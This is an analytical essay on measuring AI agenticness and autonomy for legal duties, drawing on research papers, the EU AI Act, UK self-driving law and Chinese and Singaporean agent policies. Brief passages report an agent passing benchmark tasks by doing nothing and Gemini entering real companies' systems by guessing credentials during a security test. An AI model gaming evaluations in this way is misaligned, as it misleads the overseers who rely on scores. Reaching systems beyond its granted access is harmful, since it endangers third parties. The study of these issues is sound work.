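# Can the agenticness of AI systems be measured reliably enough for legal compliance?

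## What agenticness is and what measuring it for the law requires

Agenticness is the degree to which an AI system pursues goals with little instruction, plans, and acts directly on the world. A spell-checker has almost none, while a program that plans and books a whole business trip from a one-line request has a good deal. Some laws and legislative proposals would attach duties to systems that are more agentic. Applying those duties requires a measurement that gives the same result whether the company, a regulator or a rival's expert does it.

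A firm might license one language model and use it in two ways in its accounts department. As a chat assistant, the model reads an invoice that a clerk pastes in and says whether anything looks odd, and the clerk decides what to do. As a payment agent, the same model runs overnight. Software gives it the day's invoices, lets it look up purchase orders, and forwards its payment instructions to the bank. The model's weights are identical in both uses, but a legislator might well want to treat the two differently. An assessor would then have to name the property that distinguishes them, show how much of it each one has, and expect someone with money at stake to check the answer.

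### Four characteristics

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) names four characteristics that increase a system's agency (the paper's term for agenticness) rather than defining which systems count as agents.

*Underspecification* is the degree to which a system can achieve a goal without being told concretely how. A script that only pays invoices whose numbers match a purchase order ranks low on it. A system told to "keep our suppliers paid on time" ranks high, because it has to work out whom to pay, when, and what to do if a supplier sends the same bill twice.

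*Directness of impact* is how far a system's actions change the world without a human in between. The firm's two systems are at opposite ends of this scale, because the payment agent deals with the bank directly, while the chat assistant can reach it only through the clerk.

Chan and colleagues define *goal-directedness* as the degree to which a system acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular quantifiable objective. A chat assistant that answers each question without steering towards a goal is low in goal-directedness, while a trading program that changes tactics whenever its portfolio loses value is high. The "as if" makes this the hardest of the four properties to assess, because a patient observer can fit some objective to almost any behaviour. A narrower definition, the tendency of a system to use its capabilities towards a given goal, is easier to test.

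*Long-term planning* covers decisions that depend on one another over time, and predictions over a long horizon. A payment agent is planning when it delays a transfer this week so that the account can cover salaries at the end of the month. A spam filter is not, because it judges each message separately.

Chan and colleagues illustrate agenticness with a literature review. With a search engine, the user types the queries, reads the papers and writes the notes. With WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that browsed the web to answer questions, the user could to some extent name a topic and leave the rest to the software. This is an easy case because most of the four characteristics rise together. A factory robot is a harder one. It may run for long stretches with no human operator, but Chan and colleagues call it autonomous without agency, because it works only inside the factory and affects only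 the product it is there to make. A high score on one characteristic therefore doesn't settle whether a system is agentic. Chan and colleagues write that the four count "particularly in combination", but they supply no weights and no cut-off. They didn't need either to anticipate harms, which was their purpose, but an assessor applying a statute would need both.

OpenAI published a different list the same year. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines agenticness by how well a system can adapt to reach complex goals in complex environments with "limited direct supervision". It divides agenticness into goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability and independent execution. The two lists overlap, and Bent (2025), in *The Term ‘Agent’ Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, pairs independent execution with directness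 of impact, and goal complexity with long-term planning. But OpenAI's components depend much more on how capable a system is. In one of the OpenAI paper's examples, a system that answers questions across programming and law has more goal complexity than a classifier that only sorts those questions by subject. By that standard, ChatGPT, which will discuss anything, could outscore a payment agent that handles only invoices, even though the payment agent would score higher on directness of impact. Shavit and colleagues say agenticness is conceptually distinct from performance and generality, but their goal complexity includes how wide a range of goals a system could achieve, and it is hard to see how an assessor would score that without scoring generality.

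Nobody has since settled which list is right. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, still find no standard definition, and they set two company definitions side by side. OpenAI's current definition covers "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's requires that language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". If the firm replaced its payment agent with a fixed sequence of steps in which the model only reads the totals off each invoice, the system would still make payments overnight. It would therefore arguably remain an agent under OpenAI's definition, but probably not under Anthropic's, because the steps are fixed.

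### Autonomy as something a designer sets

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) avoids part of this problem with a narrower scale that ranks agents only by the role that remains for the user. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without user involvement. The right-hand column below applies its levels to invoices.

| Level | User's role | The same invoice work at this level |
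|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The clerk plans the work and calls on the agent for single steps, such as reading a scan |
| L2 | Collaborator | Clerk and agent divide the pile; the clerk can edit or take over the agent's share at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the clerk for preferences, such as which suppliers come first |
| L4 | Approver | The agent does the work and stops for a signature before it releases money, or when it gets stuck |
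| L5 | Observer | The agent pays; the clerk can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design choice. They describe an agent working at each of five levels of autonomy with the same model, tools, computer and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States). A very capable agent can be at the lowest level if it must consult its user before each action. Conversely, an agent that does sums in the background all day without supervision, with a calculator as its only tool, is highly autonomous but can do very little.

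This is attractive for the law because someone can look up whether a payment waits for a signature, though someone can also change whether it does. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate, and they accept that a new tool or environment could invalidate a certificate.

Their sketch of how to measure the level fits the definition less well. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If the agent reaches a chosen success rate, it is rated L5. If not, the evaluator adds approvals, then consultation, then further human involvement until it passes. Under this test, a payment agent that runs unattended every night and gets a fifth of the invoices wrong would fail the first round if the required success rate were 90%. It would then receive a lower level than a more accurate agent, even though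 both run unattended. The test therefore partly measures capability, which the definition leaves out. A law meant to address unattended mistakes would need a measure that scores the less accurate agent at least as high.

The user's role also leaves out what the system can act on. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, measure that on a separate five-step scale they call agency. It runs from a model that only reasons over the text it is given, through sandboxed tools, read-only access and reversible writes, to actions that are hard to undo, with payments at the top. One of their example systems scans new legislation around the clock and posts briefings to an internal dashboard. Another updates official records, but only when a person triggers each step. The legislation scanner ranks far higher on autonomy, yet it can do very little damage. The payment agent scores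 L5 on both scales. Safin and Balta insist that the two scales are coupled in regulated work, because a system should be able to do less when fewer people are there to catch errors. That is advice about which combinations are wise, so an assessor can still score each scale separately, and the legislation scanner is a good reason to do so.

### The thing that gets the score

Nearly all the differences between the firm's two systems lie outside the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 policy and standards documents and found that many of them blur the boundary between model and system. For current neural networks, it proposes defining a *model* as the trained parameters and their architecture, and a *system* as one or more models plus an interface to an environment and the settings that connect the parts.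 Under these definitions, even the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployer writes for the model, is part of the system, not the model.

Engineers call the software around the model its *scaffold*, or sometimes its harness. The scaffold supplies tools, memory, a loop that calls the model repeatedly, and rules for when to stop. A *configuration* is a particular combination of model version, scaffold, prompt, tools, permissions and approval settings. The chat assistant and the payment agent are two configurations of the same model.

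Changing the scaffold can greatly change measured behaviour. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models through three scaffolds on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant tasks. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by as much as 28 percentage points. The baseline scaffold had a different browsing tool from the other two, so some of the gap may come from the tools rather than the loop, but a scaffold includes both. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) measured how often models follow banking conduct rules, which is closer to a compliance question. The model qwen3.8-flash-next handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a reviewer step checked its work and 82.1% when it had to search for the policy, which took it from the most compliant of four models to the least. Another model showed no scaffold effect. Neither study measured agenticness, but if the scaffold can change accuracy and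 rule-following this much, an assessor should not assume that goal-directedness stays the same across scaffolds.

How to account for the scaffold in testing depends on whether the law regulates the model or the deployed system. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing a model across several scaffolds when evaluating the model itself, and treating the scaffold as part of what is tested when evaluating a deployed system. A duty that concerns unattended payments applies to a deployed system, so under this recommendation the test would include the scaffold.

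### A grade and a verdict

Agenticness comes in degrees, but most legal duties either apply or don't. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) observes that courts ultimately have to answer yes or no, so a graded score has to be converted into a label at some point.

Bent tries to combine a minimum test for being an agent at all with a graded profile for whatever passes. To pass, a system must measurably and persistently alter its environment, pursue goals through several planned steps, and keep some record of the state of things between interactions. A simple chatbot fails and the payment agent very likely passes. A chat model with a few tools, such as one that can also save a draft to a shared folder, is harder to classify, and Bent concludes that the answer depends on the details of the implementation. A yes/no test still rests on judgements of degree, such as how much change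 to an environment is meaningful. It also makes slight errors in those judgements matter more, since two systems that barely differ can be classified differently.

### Repeatable and wrong

A measurement is *reliable* if repeating it gives the same result. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which borrows its framework from the social sciences, counts a measurement as *valid* when the scores accurately reflect the concept that the researchers set out to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads four kilos too heavy is reliable but not valid.

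An AI agent's benchmark score can be repeatable without measuring the agent's ability. The benchmark τ-bench gives agents customer-service tasks and, for many of them, checks only whether the database ends up in the right state. When the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, the right state is the one the database started in, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an agent that returns immediately without taking any action. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, and it would get the same score on every run because its behavior never changes.

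Agreement between assessors does not make a measure valid. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) points out that raters who all score the same distorted input can agree completely and still have measured the distortion. Counting tools would have this problem as a measure of agenticness. Any two assessors would reach the same count, but a research assistant with thirty read-only databases would score as more agentic than a payment agent with one connection to a bank.

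A scale can also aim at the right property but give different results when different people apply it. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) scores systems on seven dimensions, but each of its six assessments had a single assessor, in one case the system's own developer, so nobody knows whether a second assessor would agree. Similar gaps are common in papers on agent evaluation. Of the 55 that Caban surveyed, 26 report no measure of agreement between raters that corrects for chance. Caban chose the papers by topic, not at random, so the share in the whole field may differ.

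Lawyers use "reliable" to mean both repeatable and valid. In *Daubert*, its 1993 decision on scientific evidence in federal courts, the US Supreme Court wrote that evidentiary reliability rests on scientific validity, according to a commentary hosted by PBS. If an expert testifies that an agenticness score is reliable, meaning only that it is repeatable, a judge may believe that it is also valid.

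### What a measurement needs when duties hang on it

The party under the duty must be able to predict the result. Schuett traces this requirement to the EU principle of legal certainty, under which people must be able to find out exactly what their obligations are, and to the American doctrine that voids statutes so vague that ordinary people have to guess at their meaning. Definitions of AI often fail this requirement. Schuett complains that some replace one hard-to-define word, "intelligence", with another, "goal". A definition of agenticness can make the same kind of substitution without anyone noticing.

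An opponent has to be able to reproduce the result, which requires a written procedure and access to the same configuration. A written procedure does not by itself make the measurement reliable. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores rival definitions of artificial general intelligence, publishes its decision rules so that others can audit its judgements, but acknowledges that the rules "do not establish reliability in advance". Checking their reliability requires giving them to independent assessors and comparing the answers.

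A court has to be able to review the measurement. Schuett gives the Turing test, which a machine passes if its conversation is indistinguishable from a person's, as an example that fails this requirement. A court could not run that test every time the question came up. Nor could it easily repeat a week of behavioural trials on a payment agent, so the judge would depend on records of what the assessor ran and saw. Sun and colleagues therefore want each element of a legal definition to correspond to something that can be observed or documented.

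The measurement's error also has to be known. Forensic scientists learned this late. According to a summary from Temple Law School, a council of scientific advisers to the US president held in 2016 that several groups must test a forensic method empirically, to show that it is repeatable and reproducible and to estimate how often it reaches a wrong conclusion. The council had concerns even about DNA analysis.

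AI law already has one trigger that does fairly well on these criteria. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend such thresholds by arguing that training compute is easy to calculate, that outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it, and that developers who use less of it generally get a weaker model. They also call it a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk, and would use it mainly to identify which models deserve a closer look.

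Compute measurements can be useful even when they are imprecise. No standard method existed when Heim and Koessler wrote, but they thought the exact details were not critical because the compute behind large models was growing about fourfold a year. On a five-step scale of autonomy, even a one-step error matters, because it can classify a user as an observer rather than an approver. A developer can also estimate training compute before training starts, whereas the payment agent's directness of impact does not exist until somebody connects it to the bank.

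## What current laws ask about autonomy

No law in force appears to set a numerical threshold for agenticness. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven legal and policy frameworks and reports no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. Some legal texts do mention autonomy, though, and a few require someone to judge whether a system has it, or how much.

### The EU AI Act

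The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, mentions autonomy in its first definition. Under Article 3(1), the term "AI system" covers machine-based systems whose design gives them "varying levels of autonomy" and which infer from their inputs how to produce results such as predictions or decisions. This gives an assessor very little to measure. The Act's recitals explain the phrase as some degree of independence from human involvement. The firm's chat assistant and its payment agent both have that much, so both are AI systems and the definition doesn't distinguish between them.

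The Act has no category for agents either. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the term has no legal definition and that the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models cover agents. It loosely describes an agent as something that processes input from its environment and takes actions that may affect that environment, such as calling other software. The payment agent fits this description. The chat assistant might also fit if it had a search tool, but no duty depends on whether it does fit.

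Most of the Act's duties for AI systems apply to high-risk ones, and a system's intended purpose largely decides whether it is high-risk. Hiring and law enforcement are among the listed purposes, so a tool that ranks job applicants can be high-risk even if it never contacts anyone. An agent that pays a company's suppliers overnight probably isn't high-risk, however much money it moves, because paying suppliers is not on the list. An assessor can find the intended purpose in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The assessor doesn't have to measure autonomy, although an exemption in Article 6(3) does depend on how far a system influences a decision.

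The degree of autonomy matters only after a system has qualified as high-risk. Article 14 then requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, context of use and level of autonomy. A provider therefore has to judge the level of autonomy to decide how much oversight to build in. The article includes no scale for this, so two providers with similar systems could reach different judgments in good faith.

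In 2026 EU legislators postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026 to agents meant to interact with people or generate content, and these duties don't depend on the degree of autonomy either.

Autonomy can matter more for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds a certain amount, but the European Commission can also designate a model as posing such risk under the criteria in Annex XIII. Point (e) of the annex covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including its level of autonomy and the tools it has access to. The Commission says factors like these can be decisive. The provider of a designated model must assess and manage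 its risks, including those from autonomous capabilities and agentic use.

The annex doesn't define a level of autonomy, or specify a test for it or how much weight it carries against other criteria, such as the number of users. This vagueness is less harmful than it would be in a rule that companies had to apply to themselves, because the Commission makes the designation and a provider doesn't need to calculate its own score to learn whether the duties apply. But a provider contesting a designation would struggle to show that the Commission had misjudged the level of autonomy, because there is no published scale to check the judgment against.

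A harder problem is that the annex treats autonomy and tool access as properties of a model, although both depend largely on the scaffold. A provider can test how well its model uses tools in a scaffold it chooses, but it has no way of knowing whether a company has since connected the model to a bank account.

It is also unclear how far the Act applies before a model is released. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act's application to unreleased models is hard to interpret because it is product legislation, built around concepts such as placing something on the market. The Commission holds that providers' duties cover a model's whole life from the start of its large pre-training run. If Gori's doubts are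 well founded, an unreleased model could demonstrate its autonomy by breaking into a company's systems and still fall outside some of the regulator's powers.

### Self-driving vehicles

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 defines autonomous travel and names an authority that must apply the definition. Under section 1, a vehicle travels autonomously if its own equipment controls it and no person is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. To pass the Act's self-driving test, a vehicle must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and be able to do so safely and legally. The Secretary of State can then authorise it.

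The test separates autonomy from performance, which Feng and colleagues' proposed measurement of autonomy combines. A car that drives badly with nobody watching is still travelling autonomously under section 1, but it fails the self-driving test because it is unsafe. An assessor applying the same approach to the payment agent would first record that nobody checks its payments, and then ask how many it gets wrong.

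According to Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from a European think tank, when an authorised vehicle is driving itself, the manufacturer or software developer is criminally liable for the way it drives, rather than the person in charge of it. Insurers compensate victims promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the accident.

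The British statutory test is pass or fail, although the brief describes it as a scheme based on levels of autonomy and calls for a similar one for AI agents. Section 1 has no numbered levels like those in the engineers' scale of driving automation. A car that can almost manage without supervision fails, as does a car with ordinary cruise control. The test is probably easier to apply than a five-step scale would be, because the assessor has only one boundary to check.

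Interface proposes five levels for AI agents, which differ from those of Feng and colleagues. The levels are based on how general the agent's functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and what tools and environments it can reach. Users would carry most of the liability at the lowest levels, with more of it falling on developers at the highest. In the brief's summary, responsibility starts to move towards developers at Level 3, but a later passage leaves liability with users through Level 3 and moves it away from them at Levels 4 and 5. It is therefore unclear whether the developer would share liability if a Level 3 agent paid a forged invoice.

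The brief also suggests that Level 5 agents might justify strict liability, under which a party pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. Whether Level 4 agents justify it would depend on their built-in checks, such as sign-off for transactions. The brief would still require users to choose and oversee their agents with care, because someone who expected no liability might deploy a very autonomous agent carelessly.

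Much of what makes the driving test workable has no obvious counterpart in office software. Driving law can refer to a person's ability to control the steering, acceleration and braking. Interface asks whether similar parameters exist for agents but does not answer. For the payment agent, one candidate is whether a clerk can stop a transfer before the bank executes it, but that parameter would be useless for an agent that writes software. According to the brief, valid benchmarks for agent autonomy remain an open research problem, because results depend on tools, deployment limits and how people interact with the system, as well as on capability. The Secretary of State approves self-driving vehicles before use, but no authority does this for AI agents. Even for vehicles, the brief offers little evidence that the liability scheme works, because no such vehicles were in use on British roads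 in April 2025.

American authorities have also used autonomy to decide which rules apply in narrow fields. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered companies to report even minor crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems, but only serious crashes involving cars with driver-assistance features that need constant supervision. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review most weapon systems that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Both the order and the directive distinguish between kinds of operation, and neither requires a score for autonomy.

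SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, is closer to the general-purpose software that concerns the firm. Its definition of an AI model mentions autonomy, much as the EU's does, but its duties as enacted depend on training compute. The law covers developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it places heavier duties on those with large revenues. An assessor could apply both thresholds without examining what the model does on its own.

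### Agent policies in China, Singapore and the UK

On 8 May 2026 three Chinese authorities issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) gives the official definition of agents as intelligent systems capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution. The definition sets no minimum for any of these, so a generous assessor could find all five abilities in a fairly modest assistant.

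Point 6 is more useful to an assessor. It distinguishes decisions reserved for the user, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may take by itself (English translation in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*). Users must keep the right to know about the agent's autonomous actions and the final say over them.

This classifies decisions rather than whole systems. The payment agent might match invoices to purchase orders by itself, need authorisation for each transfer, and have no power to add a new supplier. Assessors could disagree about whether such an agent is "autonomous" overall and still agree on those three facts. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is an older rule of this kind that concerns solely automated decisions. The Chinese text calls for clear boundaries between the classes but leaves it to later work to determine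 which decisions belong in each.

Point 11 bases an agent's regulatory burden on its application scenario and potential impact, not on how many decisions it takes alone. Agents in sensitive sectors and key industries may face filing requirements, testing and recalls. For everyday entertainment and office work, the authorities intend to rely mainly on self-assessment, reporting, platform rules and industry self-regulation. The firm's payment agent would seem to count as office work, although it can send money to the wrong company when no one is watching. Geopolitechs expects much stricter treatment in finance, even for an agent that only assesses risk.

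The Opinions are a policy document, and much of the text calls for research and standards that don't exist yet. Point 12, for example, encourages third-party testing of agents and mutual recognition of the results, so that one tester would accept another's certificate. Mutual recognition makes sense only if testing is reliable enough for both testers to give the same agent roughly the same result, and the Opinions specify no method for checking this.

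Singapore published its own framework for agents a few months earlier, in January 2026. The University of Hong Kong's note *Chinese AI Agents Guidelines* (2026) calls it a bottom-up approach, in contrast to China's top-down one. The framework is voluntary, so misjudging an agent's autonomy under it doesn't break the law. Singapore's more general AI framework of 2020 had a category for systems with the human "out of the loop", where nobody oversees the execution of decisions. Whether a system fits that category depends on the particular deployment, and an assessor could often tell by looking at the approval settings.

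British regulators say that existing law already applies to personal AI agents. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the UK's regulators for competition, financial services, data protection and communications. Its joint statement of 30 October 2026, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to these agents. In November 2026, the DRCF's *Joint Letter on Personal AI Agents* told ministers what the regulators expect of firms that launch such products.

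*Data protection and privacy risks*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, states that an AI system's agency does not remove an organisation's responsibility for processing personal data. A firm whose agent leaks its customers' addresses therefore can't defend itself by showing that no employee was involved, and the regulator doesn't need to score the agent's autonomy before holding the firm responsible. Under UK driving law, by contrast, a finding of autonomy moves liability away from the user, so a high autonomy score would help the user's defence.

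One incident can also bring in several regulators. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data on a streaming service, which could concern all four DRCF members. If they disagreed about how autonomous the agent was, it might only be because they were applying different laws. Larry Catá Backer found a similar problem when he compared thirteen instruments on agentic AI from around the world. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Backer on China’s Regulation of Agentic AI in Comparative Perspective* (2026), shared words such as "autonomy" and "oversight" appear to mask sharp differences in how the instruments operate. An assessor therefore can't assume that a score produced for one instrument will be useful under another.

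### Whether the law describes the wrong thing

Osmond and Jego think that legal definitions of agentic AI mostly miss how it works. They argue that a language model becomes an agent through the scaffold's loop, which runs the tools the model calls and feeds the results back to it. On this account, a small, old model that runs in a loop and can write to a database has plenty of agency, while even the most advanced model has none if it only writes text. They want regulators to look at system prompts, permissions, the code that runs the loop, and sandboxing, which confines a program to a closed environment. A competent outsider with access could inspect all of these.

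Osmond and Jego's criticism is strongest against definitions that specify a particular design. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes agentic AI as an orchestrator that coordinates several agents. The payment agent is one model with a connection to a bank, so it wouldn't count as agentic AI under that description. Osmond and Jego also object to reserving the term for the top levels of an autonomy scale. Agents one level down can already plan and carry out several steps with tools, but a duty limited to the top levels wouldn't cover them.

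They are less convincing when they deny that autonomy comes in degrees. They call "levels of autonomy", an idea they find in the AI Act and several other texts, a fallacy because moving from a single response to a loop changes a system's structure. An engineer could easily check the code for a loop, but this test would group very different systems together. Safin and Balta's legislation scanner, which only posts briefings, very likely runs in a loop, and few legislators would want to treat it like a looping system that can empty a bank account.

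Osmond and Jego's own wording also makes autonomy a matter of degree. At one point they describe it as the absence of a human confirmation step between the model's output and the execution of a call, but a system can require confirmation only for transfers above €10,000. Their proposed definition of agentic AI requires "minimal human intervention", which somebody would have to quantify. It also refers to "perceiving" and "planning", although elsewhere they criticise regulators for using the language of human thought.

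They are also too confident when they write that prompts, permissions and the code around the model strictly bound what an agent does. In the Google incident, Gemini got into real companies' systems partly by guessing credentials. A list of the access the testers meant to give it would probably not have included those companies' systems.

Defenders of purpose-based rules can reply that the law doesn't need to describe the loop. The Commission comes close to this position when it holds that the Act's definitions already cover agents. In September 2026 its spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. A biased hiring tool harms applicants whether or not it runs in a loop. Its purpose is also written down, so two assessors who read the same documents will usually agree on it. Osmond and Jego object that a fixed purpose can't describe a system that finds its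 own way to a goal, but a purpose doesn't have to specify how the system reaches the goal. The payment agent's purpose is to pay suppliers, whatever order it pays them in and however it looks up their details.

This answer works well for systems with one job, but less well for a general office agent that can pay bills, send email and edit personnel records, because its purpose changes with each user request. Interface similarly argues that use-based rules get harder to apply when a system can work in many contexts with different risks. Purpose also fails to distinguish the firm's two systems, since both exist to process invoices. A law aimed at unapproved payments would have to refer to approval steps and permissions, which the firm can change quickly.

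## Fixing the configuration to be scored

If the firm's payment agent waited for a clerk's signature, somebody could remove that step in a minute, and any earlier score would describe a system no longer in use. An assessor therefore has to decide which system to score before starting. For the invoice software, the assessor could choose from at least four options: the language model, the product as its vendor ships it, the most autonomous setting a customer can reach, and the firm's own deployment.

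### Model, product or deployment

Scoring the model would require the fewest assessments, because one could cover every product that uses it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that almost all of thirty prominent agents relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so a few assessments could cover most of them. But autonomy depends heavily on the scaffold, so the score would partly reflect whichever scaffold the assessor picked for the test. Staufer and colleagues warn that regulators and buyers who rely on documentation of the model alone may get false assurance about the agent.

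The product as shipped is easier to define, because every customer starts with the same defaults and a regulator can buy a copy. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, for example, is read-only by default and asks before it edits a file or runs a command. A score based on these defaults would describe the product fairly for a customer who changes nothing, but it would miss the auto-approve mode, in which Claude Code takes several steps without asking. Some products also have few defaults to score. HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which companies build their own agents, gives customers templates to fill in, so the agent that runs is partly the customer's work.

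An assessor who scores the most autonomous reachable setting will catch the auto-approve mode, and the vendor can't lower that score by shipping a cautious default. But it is hard to decide which settings count as reachable. A programmer can put almost any model in a loop and give it a bank login, so without some limit every product would score near the top. One workable limit is to count only the settings that the vendor's menus offer to a customer who writes no code. Even then, the score overstates how agentic most copies are, because a copy whose user never turns on auto-approve gets the same score as one whose user always does.

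A product may not have a single most agentic setting. Claude Code has a sandbox mode that asks for permission less often but confines commands to part of the file system and network. This mode is more autonomous than the default, but its actions can affect less. An assessor would have to score it separately from auto-approve, since neither is clearly more agentic on every property.

The deployment as used reflects the actual risks most closely, because it includes the firm's prompt, bank limits and habits. For example, the settings may give the clerk the role of approver, but a clerk who signs every batch of payments without reading it does little more than an observer would. Scoring this configuration is expensive because every customer needs a separate assessment. It is also difficult because neither the platform nor the customer can see the whole system. Staufer and colleagues point out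 that HubSpot cannot anticipate every deployment of its platform, and its customers cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves.

The configuration to score should depend on who has the duty. A vendor can answer only for the settings it offers, so if the duty is on vendors, the product should be scored at both its default settings and its most autonomous ones. If the firm has a duty to supervise payments, its own deployment should be scored.

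Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system's intended purpose includes high-risk uses if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding them in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes them. The guidelines are a non-binding draft and concern purpose, not autonomy, but similar reasoning would count an auto-approve mode that the vendor offers towards a product's score, even if it ships switched off.

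### The 2025 AI Agent Index

The Index shows how much an assessor can learn about autonomy from documents. Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate products and kept 30 that were prominent, general-purpose and open to the public at the end of 2025. To qualify as agentic, a product had to reach at least L2 on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale, make at least three tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer, and handle underspecified instructions.

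Seven of the researchers then filled in 45 fields for each product, from its price to its approval rules, for a total of 1,350. They worked from public documents, websites and demos, and opened accounts where they could to inspect the interface, but they ran no behavioural tests. If a platform let customers build their own agents, the researchers assessed the most capable version that a customer could readily configure. This is close to assessing the most autonomous setting a customer could reach, though a very capable agent can still stop for approval at every step.

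The Index assigns these levels of autonomy:

| Product | Level | What happens at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Chat-first assistants (Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT) | L1 to L3 | The assistant carries out one set of actions and waits for the next message |
| Browser agents | L4 to L5 | The user has little chance to step in once the agent starts |
| Enterprise platforms, during design | L1 to L2 | The customer sets triggers, actions and limits, with some help from the AI |
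| Enterprise agents, once deployed | L3 to L5 | An event such as a new email starts the agent, and nobody takes part in the run |
| Claude Code | L1 to L4 | The level depends on whether the user chooses plan mode or auto-approve |

With the enterprise agents, an assessor could easily score the wrong configuration. A clerk might spend an afternoon arranging an invoice workflow on screen and deciding every step, which is L1 work. That night, the same workflow could run at L5 each time an invoice arrives. The vendor's demonstration video would probably show the clerk arranging the workflow rather than the workflow running on its own.

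Modes within one product can differ just as much. Staufer and colleagues give the example of a chat product that is at L1 in regular chat and at L3 to L5 in "deep research", where the assistant works through a long search by itself, so one subscription can span the whole scale. This is also inconsistent with the Index's range of L1 to L3 for chat-first assistants, which seems to describe only their ordinary conversations.

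For the Index, at least one other annotator reviewed every entry. The annotators found discrepancies in only 37 of the 1,350 fields (2.7%) and settled them by discussion. This figure doesn't measure inter-rater agreement on autonomy, for three reasons. The reviewers could see the first annotator's answer, which makes agreement more likely. The 1,350 fields also include facts on which nobody should disagree, such as the developer's name and place of incorporation. And because each annotator handled certain categories of field across all the products, the autonomy levels may be consistent with one another even if a different annotator would have chosen different ones.

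The researchers also found no public information for 227 fields. Four agents that run autonomously, including HubSpot's and IBM's, had no documented way to stop them. A way to stop them may not exist, or it may just be undocumented. The researchers gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the thirty sent substantive comments. An assessor with legal powers could demand the missing documents.

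### How far results move when one element changes

Fixing the configuration matters less if small changes to it barely affect the result. The experiments below, like Starace's comparison of scaffolds, measured task success rather than agenticness. Such changes might affect an agenticness score more or less than they affect a success rate.

The largest effects come from changing the scaffold. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) reconstructed which model and scaffold produced each entry on the leaderboard of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst result was 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which appeared with nine scaffolds, solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks. Different teams submitted these entries at different times, so other things probably varied besides the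 scaffold.

A smaller experiment controlled this better. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) ran three models on customer-service tasks and changed only the scaffold setting. All three models did worst under ReAct, one of the four scaffolds, where GPT-4o's success rate fell from 0.667 to 0.400. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 under one scaffold, tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under another, and came last under ReAct. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because each task was worth about 0.067 of the success rate, which implies that there were only fifteen tasks and that GPT-4o's drop amounts to four of them.

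Other comparisons found little or no difference in success between scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) examined whether METR was underrating models by testing them in its own simple scaffolds. It compared time horizons, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete about half the time. Claude Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in METR's version of ReAct. When METR resampled the results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. GPT-5 did no better in OpenAI's Codex than in METR's other scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points between scaffolds.

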